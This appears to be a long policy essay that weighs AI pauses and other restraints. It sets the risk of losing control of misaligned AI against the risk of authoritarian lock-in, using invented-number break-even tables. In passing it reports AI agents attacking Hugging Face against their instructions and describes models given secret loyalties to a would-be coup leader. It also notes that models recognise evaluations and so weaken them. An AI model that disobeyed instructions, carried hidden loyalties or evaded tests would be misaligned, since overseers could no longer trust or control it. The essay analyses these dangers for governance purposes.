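(m₀ − m₁) × M > (k₁ − k₀) × K + C

For a restriction to be worthwhile, the fall in the probability of losing control times the loss from losing control must exceed the rise in the probability of lock-in times the loss from lock-in, plus the restriction's other costs.

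Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-year American pause cuts the probability of losing control from 10% to 6% and raises the probability of lock-in from 5% to 12%. Because the first risk falls by 4 percentage points and the second rises by 7, a pause with no other downsides is better if lock-in is less than 4/7, or about 57%, as bad as losing control. The pause may therefore be the better choice even though it raises the total chance of catastrophe from 15% to 18%.

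The table shows the results for different numbers. A result above 100% means the pause is better even if lock-in is somewhat worse than losing control.

| Change to the example | Fall in loss of control | Rise in lock-in | The pause is better if lock-in is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 points | 7 points | 57% as bad |
| **Both dangers start 10 points higher** | 4 points | 7 points | 57% as bad |
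| **The pause prevents twice as much loss of control** | 8 points | 7 points | 114% as bad |
| **The pause gives up less of the lead** | 4 points | 2 points | 200% as bad |
| **The pause gives up more of the lead** | 4 points | 14 points | 29% as bad |
| **The year's delay costs $5 trillion** | 4 points | 7 points | 45% as bad |

(The bottom row uses the invented cost of delay from the earlier break-even table and Posner's $600 trillion for extinction.)

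The starting probabilities affect the result only by limiting how far each danger can fall. Two people can disagree about whether the chance of losing control is 10% or 20% and still agree about a pause, as long as they agree about what it would change. The limit matters when the danger is small. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is right and a pause eliminates the danger, the pause is worthwhile only if lock-in is less than about 5% as bad as extinction. With the AI experts' 3%, the threshold is 43%.

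If restraint lowers the chance of losing control of AI by more than it raises the chance of lock-in, and its other downsides are small, then anyone who thinks lock-in is no worse than extinction can conclude that restraint is better without deciding exactly how bad lock-in is. If it raises the chance of lock-in by more, they have to judge how bad lock-in is compared with extinction.

This is still an expected-value calculation, so it needs probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. Suppose an analyst can say only that a pause would reduce the chance of loss of control by one to six percentage points and raise the chance of lock-in by one to ten. The break-even figure could then be anywhere from 10% to 600%, and the test wouldn't settle whether to pause. It would still show her which facts to look for, and that anyone who mentions only one of the dangers hasn't made a case.

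### What if the rival loses control too?

The fall from 10% to 6% has to cover the whole world, including any accidents a rival might cause. Suppose the pause cuts the danger of losing control of American AI from 10% to 3%, but raises by ten points the chance that a rival is first to build AI strong enough to dominate everyone else. If the rival then loses control in three cases out of ten, that adds three points to the danger, for a total of 6%. In the other seven cases, the rival rules permanently, which accounts for the seven-point rise in lock-in.

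| Chance that a leading rival loses control | Net fall in loss of control | Rise in lock-in | The pause is better if lock-in is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 7 points | 10 points | 70% as bad |
| **30%** | 4 points | 7 points | 57% as bad |
| **50%** | 2 points | 5 points | 40% as bad |
| **70%** | None | 3 points | Never better |

A country with a careless rival therefore has less reason to pause alone and more reason to get the rival to pause too. A joint pause would reduce the danger from both countries' AI and give neither the lead.

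*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out similar thresholds for a leading country and the one behind it. A country's "cooperation threshold" is how bad losing control must be for it to pause if the other pauses too, and a second threshold applies if the other keeps racing. Both thresholds depend on how far ahead the leader is. In some cases, both countries race even though they accept that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. In others, both would prefer a joint pause, but each is afraid of being the only one to stop.

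Whether diplomacy must enforce a pause or mainly verify it depends on what each country would want to do if its rival stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), set out their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing whatever the other does. If that were right, a promise to pause would be worthless without enforcement. But a country that thinks losing control of AI is bad enough wouldn't want to race against a rival that had stopped, so it would mainly need a way to check that the rival had stopped. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests why a country might think this. The winner may deploy an unsafe system before it has established control, so winning could be worse than not racing. The paper doesn't estimate how likely that is, and concedes that the argument weakens if leaders believe they can control the AI.

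### Would authoritarian rule be permanent?

The example assumes that any rival with a decisive lead and control of its AI would rule the world for ever. That takes two further steps, each of which could fail:

rise in lock-in = rise in the chance that a rival gets decisive AI first × chance that it keeps control × chance that it imposes its rule on others × chance that nobody ever ends that rule

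In the example, this is 10 points × 0.7 × 1 × 1 = 7 points. If people had an even chance of eventually ending the dictatorship, the rise in lock-in would be only 3.5 points, and the pause would be better unless lock-in were at least 114% as bad as losing control. (A long but temporary dictatorship would still be terrible, so it would belong among the other costs.)

According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states, though these regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. Nazi Germany, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years, fell in less than thirteen. But Caplan warns against drawing much comfort from so few cases, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. A world dictatorship with loyal robots would face no foreign armies and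 have little reason to fear a revolt.

It is less clear that a country with better AI could establish such a dictatorship. When Bostrom raised this possibility with him, Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to take over the world. The small gap between American and Chinese models since then supports him. Aschenbrenner would answer that the gap could widen suddenly once AI does most AI research, and that a lead of months might then be enough. Nobody has seen this happen, so past gaps don't rule it out.

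### Would a Chinese lead threaten other countries?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* challenges the assumption that a rival would impose its rule on others. It criticizes Amodei, who concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI. The essay argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether that government is aggressive.

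This distinction matters because the test should count only the increase in risk caused by American restraint. A permanent dictatorship inside China would be a disaster for more than a billion people, but Amodei himself says it may be the default outcome there. He also thinks that even if several powers had equally strong AI, each could use it to repress its own population. An American lead wouldn't necessarily prevent either outcome, so a pause may not make either much more likely.

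But a government's past behaviour isn't a reliable guide to what it would do with overwhelming power. A country may leave its neighbours alone because attacking them is dangerous, and superintelligence could remove that danger. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese government's intentions, and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. He doesn't want to rely on that, partly because the government already says it wants to take over Taiwan. If there were a 50% chance, rather than a certainty, that a leading China would impose its rule on the world, the risk of lock-in would again rise by 3.5 points. The chance that China would lose control of its AI would stay the same, because that could happen whatever its intentions were.

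Talk of a race can also make a rival more dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account, which treats AI mainly as a matter of national security, helps to create the dangerous world it describes. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but think it might feel forced to try if Americans insist that the race has begun. If so, going ahead to beat China makes the outcome it is supposed to prevent more likely, and k₀ in the formula is higher than supporters of racing assume.

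### Could someone at home seize power?

A rival government isn't the only possible source of lock-in. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. Someone who seizes power normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought, a research group, gives three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove that need:

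- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone.
- The head of an AI company could give models a secret loyalty to himself. Those models would then help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until some of them controlled military robots.
- A few officials or executives could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan a coup or hack into robots that the army already uses.

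If this happened in the country with the strongest AI, the new ruler might be able to dominate the rest of the world. Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI just below the Chinese Communist Party as potential threats, and puts AI companies further down his list. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce an American dictator. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants people to be able to correct their mistakes, which gives him a reason to worry about a permanent ruler of either country.

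So the test should count lock-in from any source. Suppose that, in the example, the pause also cuts the chance of a permanent coup at home from 4% to 2% by giving legislators time to set up safeguards. The total rise in lock-in risk falls to five points, and the pause is better if lock-in is less than 80% as bad as losing control. But if the government enforces restraint by moving all advanced AI into one state-run project, the chance of a coup might instead rise from 4% to 8%. The total rise would then be 11 points, and the pause would be better only if lock-in were less than 36% as bad. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly higher with a single project and advises against centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary.

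Forethought also believes that countermeasures could make a coup very unlikely. It recommends checking models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Most of these measures don't require a pause, so anyone who cites the danger of coups as a reason to pause has to explain why the extra time is necessary.

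A coup could also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. Forethought warns that a misaligned AI might help with a coup and then remove the new ruler. Safeguards against coups may therefore reduce both dangers in the test.

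### Could a race lead to sabotage or war?

Going ahead might also provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would tolerate a rival building superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control or lost it. The threatened power could tamper with a model through a well-placed or blackmailed insider, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling over the internet, or, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the building. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would be easy to spot by satellite and hard to protect.

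Aschenbrenner agrees that countries will have strong reasons to strike first, because they will have only a limited time before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. He wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win before offering China a deal, but that is also when China would have the most reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips.

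The test can also include the risk of war. Suppose the pause in the example cut the chance of a major war from 5% to 3%, and such a war were a fifth as bad as extinction. That would be worth as much as cutting the chance of loss of control by a further 0.4 percentage points. The pause would then be better if lock-in were less than 63% as bad as extinction, compared with 57% before. The effect is small unless war is likely or nearly as bad as extinction.

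More importantly, sabotage works in both directions. If China could cripple an American project, the United States could probably cripple a Chinese one, even without the best AI. A country that paused would then have some protection against a rival that didn't, so pausing would raise the risk of lock-in by less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which countries keep one another's AI weak through threats of sabotage, and says it may be the default. This would be a dangerous way to enforce restraint, because a cyberattack could escalate into a wider conflict. But someone who thinks sabotage is easy can't also assume that an American pause would leave China free to build superintelligence.

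### Does a second catastrophe cancel the exception?

When both options could end in catastrophe, maximin doesn't remove the need to compare them. Sunstein's conditions for using maximin require that one worst case be much worse than the other and that caution not bring extreme losses. A serious danger of lock-in may violate both. The first condition might still hold if lock-in is far less bad than extinction, but it fails if a rival's AI could also kill everyone.

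The two dangers don't cancel each other out. In Manson's example of the rival gods, each threat is equally imaginary, so neither gives anyone a reason to act. Here, there is some evidence for both threats. AI agents have attacked a company against their instructions, and totalitarian governments have ruled large countries for decades. These precedents cover only the early steps, since no AI has resisted every attempt to stop it and no government has ruled the world. Even if the evidence for the two threats is comparable, they can still differ greatly in probability and severity, and restraint may change one much more than the other.

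Part of the exception therefore survives. It still gives people a reason to act on a catastrophic danger before anyone has proved it, but that reason now applies to the dangers on both sides. If one side only has to show that its catastrophe is plausible, so should the other. A critic of a pause can't dismiss misalignment as speculative while treating permanent Chinese rule as a fact, and a supporter can't do the reverse.

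The choice is also about how much restraint to apply. A country with a lead can use part of it at little risk, so the first months of a pause may hardly raise the chance of lock-in, while later months raise it quickly. Aschenbrenner therefore cares whether the lead is two years or two months. He says the United States might need to stop for about six months at a critical moment. In January, Amodei was willing to slow down only as much as a lead gained through chip controls allowed. He called any more substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slowdown. The test allows for such a change, because new evidence of misaligned behaviour can raise someone's estimate of what extra time would prevent.

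The next table extends the one-year example to shorter pauses, again with invented numbers, and assumes that lock-in is half as bad as losing control.

| Length of American pause | Fall in loss of control | Rise in lock-in | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| **6 months** | 2.5 points | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| **12 months** | 4 points | 7 points | 0.5 points |

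All three pauses pass the break-even test, but the six-month pause is the best. Extending it to a year would reduce the danger from misaligned AI by another 1.5 points but raise the chance of lock-in by five points, which count for 2.5. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. If it didn't, a longer lead would do little to reduce the danger of losing control. If China paused at the same time, the chance of lock-in would rise much more slowly, so the best pause could be considerably longer than six months.

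## Can AI be restrained without creating the risks the objection names?

The six-month pause in the last example was worthwhile even though it raised the chance of lock-in by two percentage points. A better-designed restriction might provide time without raising that chance. Graham and Wiener would call that a risk-superior move, because it reduces one danger without increasing the other.

A move can look risk-superior just because someone has overlooked some of the risks. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, takes an example from Graham and Wiener. When governments phased out CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to two families of substitutes. One does a tenth as much damage to ozone and the other does none. The substitutes trap only about a fifth as much heat, so the switch seems to help the climate too.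 But by destroying ozone, CFCs also cool the planet about as much as they warm it. The substitutes lack this offsetting effect, so replacing CFCs may have added to global warming. Some substitutes also proved toxic to laboratory animals, and their price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries.

For restraints on AI, the target risk is that people lose control of a misaligned system. The countervailing risks are that a rival takes the lead, defenders lack tools, safety researchers lack models, an overhang builds up, or whoever enforces the rules becomes too powerful. Few measures avoid all of these. Those that do are always worth taking if they are easy to carry out, but they may not reduce the target risk enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one measure cuts the chance of losing control by half a percentage point and has no drawbacks, while another cuts it by four points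 but raises the chance of lock-in by two. The second is better unless lock-in is more than 1.75 times as bad as losing control.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

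1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can inspect the training process as well as finished models and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Embedding evaluators is the closest of the three steps to a risk-superior move. Evaluators barely slow a company down, so they give rivals little help, and they can check whether the company keeps its other promises. Their main drawback is that more people see the company's secrets and could leak them. Coordination among companies is harder.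 Amodei says some forms are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

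The wait applies only to research on capabilities, so the company could use the new model for safety research in the meantime, or give it to people who defend important software. Safety researchers would get a head start with each new model, much as defenders did through Project Glasswing. As with any exemption for safety research, someone would have to decide which projects qualify.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It has also delayed its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Better security is a risk-superior move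 because it makes it harder for criminals to steal and misuse the model and for a rival government to erase the American lead by copying it.

### Why does Amodei still reject a pause?

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also believes people can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed that.

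The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that they don't join. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause frontier development temporarily or at least slow it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is hard to reconcile with calling every pause undesirable, though Amodei may doubt that anyone could arrange one. The loss of benefits is a strong argument against a long pause but a much weaker one against a pause of a few months. Lifland disputes that people can build AI safely at the speed Amodei has in mind.

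A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company does. Stopping would then make a good outcome less likely.

That argument assumes that Anthropic would get there first. If it has only a one-in-three chance of doing so, continuing raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. It also assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If competition from Anthropic cut their chance of success from 60% to 50%, the gain would disappear:

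(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 50%) = 60%

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because they want to hire the people those practices attract. He says this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this is a poor tradeoff because Anthropic's own standards are still far too low (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

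### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how long each measure would delay two milestones, first AI that fully automates AI research and then AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

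| Measure | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60–90 day wait** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| **14-day wait** | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining does much less, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks his estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

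Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each new generation of models. If superintelligence were six generations away and all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half of that. They point out that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

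Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei proposed the wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide ranges.

The forecast behind them is uncertain too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of their model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result will hold up in real use. This one change delays the white-collar milestone by 20 months, from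 June 2027 to February 2029, which is at least four times as long as any delay in the table.

If the estimates are roughly right, Amodei's proposal doesn't meet his goal. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would provide only about four months. An agency could lengthen the wait, but American companies would give up more of their lead unless Chinese companies waited too. Four months is already longer than the lowest estimate of that lead and half the highest. The wait is therefore not quite risk-superior, though it gives up much less of the lead than a full stop would.

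### The White House Accord and the limits of promises

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary accord that Trump favoured in September, covers more of the industry. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But it does nothing to slow foreign developers.

Voluntary terms avoid some countervailing risks because they give no official new powers, and a company can abandon them if a dangerous rival starts to pull ahead. But a company is most tempted to abandon them when a competitor is close behind, which is also when leaders cut safety most in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors.

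The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the promises are far too weak in any case. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85. He thinks the driver needs to stop. The comparison is persuasive if stopping is safe, but most of the dispute is about whether rival developers are close enough behind to make stopping dangerous.

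Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company is giving up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators with access to the company's earlier plans could settle the question by comparing those plans with what the company did.

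Others suspect that slowing down would benefit the leading company commercially. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Scientific American reported similar doubts about the company's call in June for a pause, which came days after it filed confidentially for that sale.

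Whether a restriction protects the leading company depends on its design. A pause that stops every company at once keeps the leader ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so if every company adopted it, the leader would have to wait while companies with weaker models carried on. Evaluators and audits cost a small company a larger share of its income, so a law should probably exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier.

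A law would meet part of Karpf's objection, since legislators would set the pace instead of Amodei. Amodei wants a law too, and says companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also wants the government to be able to block training or release when a model poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that limits arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions will be unavoidable because nobody can measure the risk well, but he still prefers them to letting companies judge their own models.

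### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

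This order would provide the missing evidence about whether China would match American restraint and how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Specifying when to resume also limits how much of the lead could be lost if negotiations fail.

China could take advantage of that limit. If its leaders knew that the American lead was about three months, they could prolong the talks until their own developers caught up. American negotiators would need an early test of good faith, such as asking China to let inspectors into a few large data centres within weeks. The threat to resume development would give China some reason to agree, since a renewed race would endanger it too.

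Resuming may also be harder than Lifland's plan assumes. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter". People might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Such a winter seems unlikely after a three-month pause, because companies could keep earning money from their existing models, but it is more plausible after several years.

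The fear of an AI winter also conflicts with the fear of an overhang, because companies that lose their investors will buy fewer chips during the pause. Someone can worry about both, but the same pause can't fully produce both.

### A verified agreement between the United States and China

One of the deals Lifland would like to negotiate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to lead a coalition that could stop the development of superintelligence everywhere,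 possibly for decades.

The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

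Inspectors would count chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year:

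operations needed after t years = operations needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²² operations, too small to need approval, could produce what a banned run of 10²⁴ produces today. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to do the same. The restriction would also reduce the overhang.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and people would lose some of the benefits of better AI. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Using Posner's deliberately low figure for the cost of extinction, removing a 10% chance of it is worth $60 trillion. That is less than the $100 trillion cost of a 20-year ban in the earlier break-even table, which is an invented figure. Their agreement would cost less than a complete ban because existing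 AI would stay in use, but the length of the halt can matter even to someone who accepts the 10% estimate.

Defenders would also lack new frontier models. That would matter less than under a unilateral pause, because attackers would have no new models either unless somebody cheated.

### How easily could a country cheat?

The two main threats to the agreement are secret state projects and countries that never join. How likely inspectors are to find a secret project depends on how long it takes. If they have the same independent chance of finding it each month, then:

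chance of missing it = (1 − monthly chance of finding it)^(months the project takes)

Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of detecting a secret project. They would miss a six-month project 53% of the time and an 18-month project 15% of the time. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips, which preserves some of the overhang and means a country that decided to cheat could move quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and hardly any project would escape notice. But people would lose the AI they already use.

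If inspectors found a violation, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. That brings back the danger of sabotage escalating into war, though under agreed rules the accused country would at least know what it had to stop doing. If leaders suspected a project they couldn't find, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

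Enforcement would also concentrate power. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the council that governs the agreement. Each could check the other, but together they could decide what research everyone else may do and which computers they may have. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and transparency. Their argument is fair against an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that their agreement would concentrate less power than a milder measure, such as a waiting period with embedded evaluators.

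They don't expect governments to sign soon, so they propose starting with low-risk transparency and confidence-building measures. They argue that governments should hurry because it is much easier to halt training before anyone has built a dangerous model than to control every computer that could run it afterwards.

### Preparing to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) of LawAI, an institute that studies AI and the law, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need to restrain it later. Winter and Bullock also argue that some policies make AI considerably safer with little harm to innovation, and that governments should adopt these aggressively.

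The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI may bring a change at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Governments will inevitably oversee a technology that matters so much for national security.
- It takes years to build the capacity to do this well.

Preparing to restrict AI gives a government option value. A state that has trained inspectors and the legal power to halt a training run can use them if the danger grows and leave them unused if it doesn't. Preparation hardly slows developers, so it is close to risk-superior. But it creates powers that a later government could abuse, for example by blocking the models of companies that oppose it.

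The claim that capacity takes years to build is a reason to prepare early, but it also means that preparation may finish too late. If AI automates AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and a competent agency takes three years to build, the agency will not be ready in time unless something slows AI down first. On ronbodkin's slower forecast, the government would have more than a year longer. Anyone who wants to prepare but opposes all restraint is therefore relying on a slow forecast, and a longer waiting period would protect against that forecast being wrong.

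### When to stop, monitor or proceed

Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, offers a way to decide when such powers should come into use. He compares two mistakes a regulator can make, stopping something harmless and allowing something harmful:

cost ratio = (chance it is harmless × extra cost of wrongly stopping it) ÷ (chance it is harmful × extra cost of wrongly allowing it)

If the ratio is very low, the regulator should stop the activity without waiting for more evidence, which Kaivanto calls a red light. If it is very high, she should let the activity proceed, which is a green light. In between is an amber zone, where she should wait and monitor because further evidence could change her decision.

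The width of the amber zone depends on how well tests can tell harmful models from harmless ones. Suppose harmless models score 0 on average and harmful ones score d, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The regulator does best to stop any model that scores above:

cutoff = ln(cost ratio) ÷ d + d ÷ 2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new models are harmful. Stopping any model causes a loss of 1, allowing a harmful one causes a loss of 101, and allowing a harmless one causes no loss. A countervailing risk, such as a rival's gain, adds to the loss from stopping a model, whether or not that model is harmful.

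| Test and countervailing risk | Cost ratio | Harmless models stopped | Harmful models stopped | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak test (d = 1), no countervailing risk** | 0.01 | Nearly all | Nearly all | Stop |
| **Weak test, countervailing risk of 10** | 0.12 | 95% | 99.5% | Monitor |
| **Weak test, countervailing risk of 50** | 1.02 | 30% | 68% | Monitor |
| **Weak test, countervailing risk of 99** | 100 | Almost none | Almost none | Proceed |
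| **Strong test (d = 3), no countervailing risk** | 0.01 | 51% | 99.9% | Monitor |

With a weak test, the regulator stops every model when stopping carries little risk, and allows every model when stopping is nearly as dangerous as the harm it would prevent. A stronger test lets her approve about half of the harmless models while still catching almost every harmful one. Better testing is therefore a risk-superior move, meaning that it reduces both the risk from AI and the risk from restricting it. But models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes the tests weaker by lowering d.

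Kaivanto also uses the model to explain why people become polarised. If they don't trust the tests at all, even a slight difference in how they weigh the two mistakes will lead some to demand a ban and others to demand no restrictions.

His model avoids Sunstein's paralysis because the regulator weighs the harm from a precaution instead of rejecting every precaution that causes harm. She also has to name a particular measure before asking whether precaution justifies it, since each measure has different drawbacks.

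Regulators often keep a new product in the amber zone with a "sandbox", in which a company tests the product under supervision, usually for about six months and on a small scale. These limits reduce the harm a mistake can do while the company and the regulator learn about the product. Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called AI Airlock for AI used as a medical device.

Kaivanto thinks general-purpose models fit this arrangement badly. Regulators can list what might go wrong with a program that reads X-rays, but not with a model that people can use for almost anything, combine with other tools, or run on their own computers in another country. Without such a list, nobody can work out how much harm a mistake could do. A regulator might instead limit who uses the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But having few users doesn't guarantee that an accident will be small, since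 the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a company's own test.

The same gap in knowledge limits Kaivanto's model as a guide to frontier AI, and he admits that opposing interest groups will dispute the numbers. For a general-purpose AI system, the formula is more useful for identifying which cost people disagree about than for reaching a verdict.

### What each design leaves in place

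The designs differ in how much time they could buy and in which dangers they leave for someone to manage.

| Design | Time it could buy | Main countervailing risk left in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Almost none by themselves | More insiders who could leak secrets |
| **White House Accord** | Little, since companies can ignore it | A false sense of security |
| **60–90 day wait** | About 2 to 5 months | Foreign rivals that don't wait gain ground |
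| **Pause, negotiate, resume slowly** | Months, or years if talks succeed | China stalls while it catches up, and chips accumulate |
| **Verified agreement** | Years or decades if it holds | Secret projects, concentrated power, lost benefits and some overhang |
| **Radical optionality** | None until a government uses its powers | Officials abuse the powers |
| **Sandboxes** | Little for general-purpose models | Useful products arrive later |

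Some of these measures make others safer. Evaluators who already work inside a company can check whether it observes a waiting period, and inspectors who gain experience at home will be better at verifying a treaty. Better security for model weights stops a rival from using a pause to steal what it would otherwise have to build. A government could therefore start with evaluators, security and a short wait, then lengthen the wait as other countries adopted it, so that each extra month took less away from the country's lead.

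Lifland would object that going step by step may take too long. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, a government that spends the year building trust will miss the period when a pause was easiest to arrange. The government could reduce that danger by opening talks with China while it introduces the first domestic rules, since neither has to come first.
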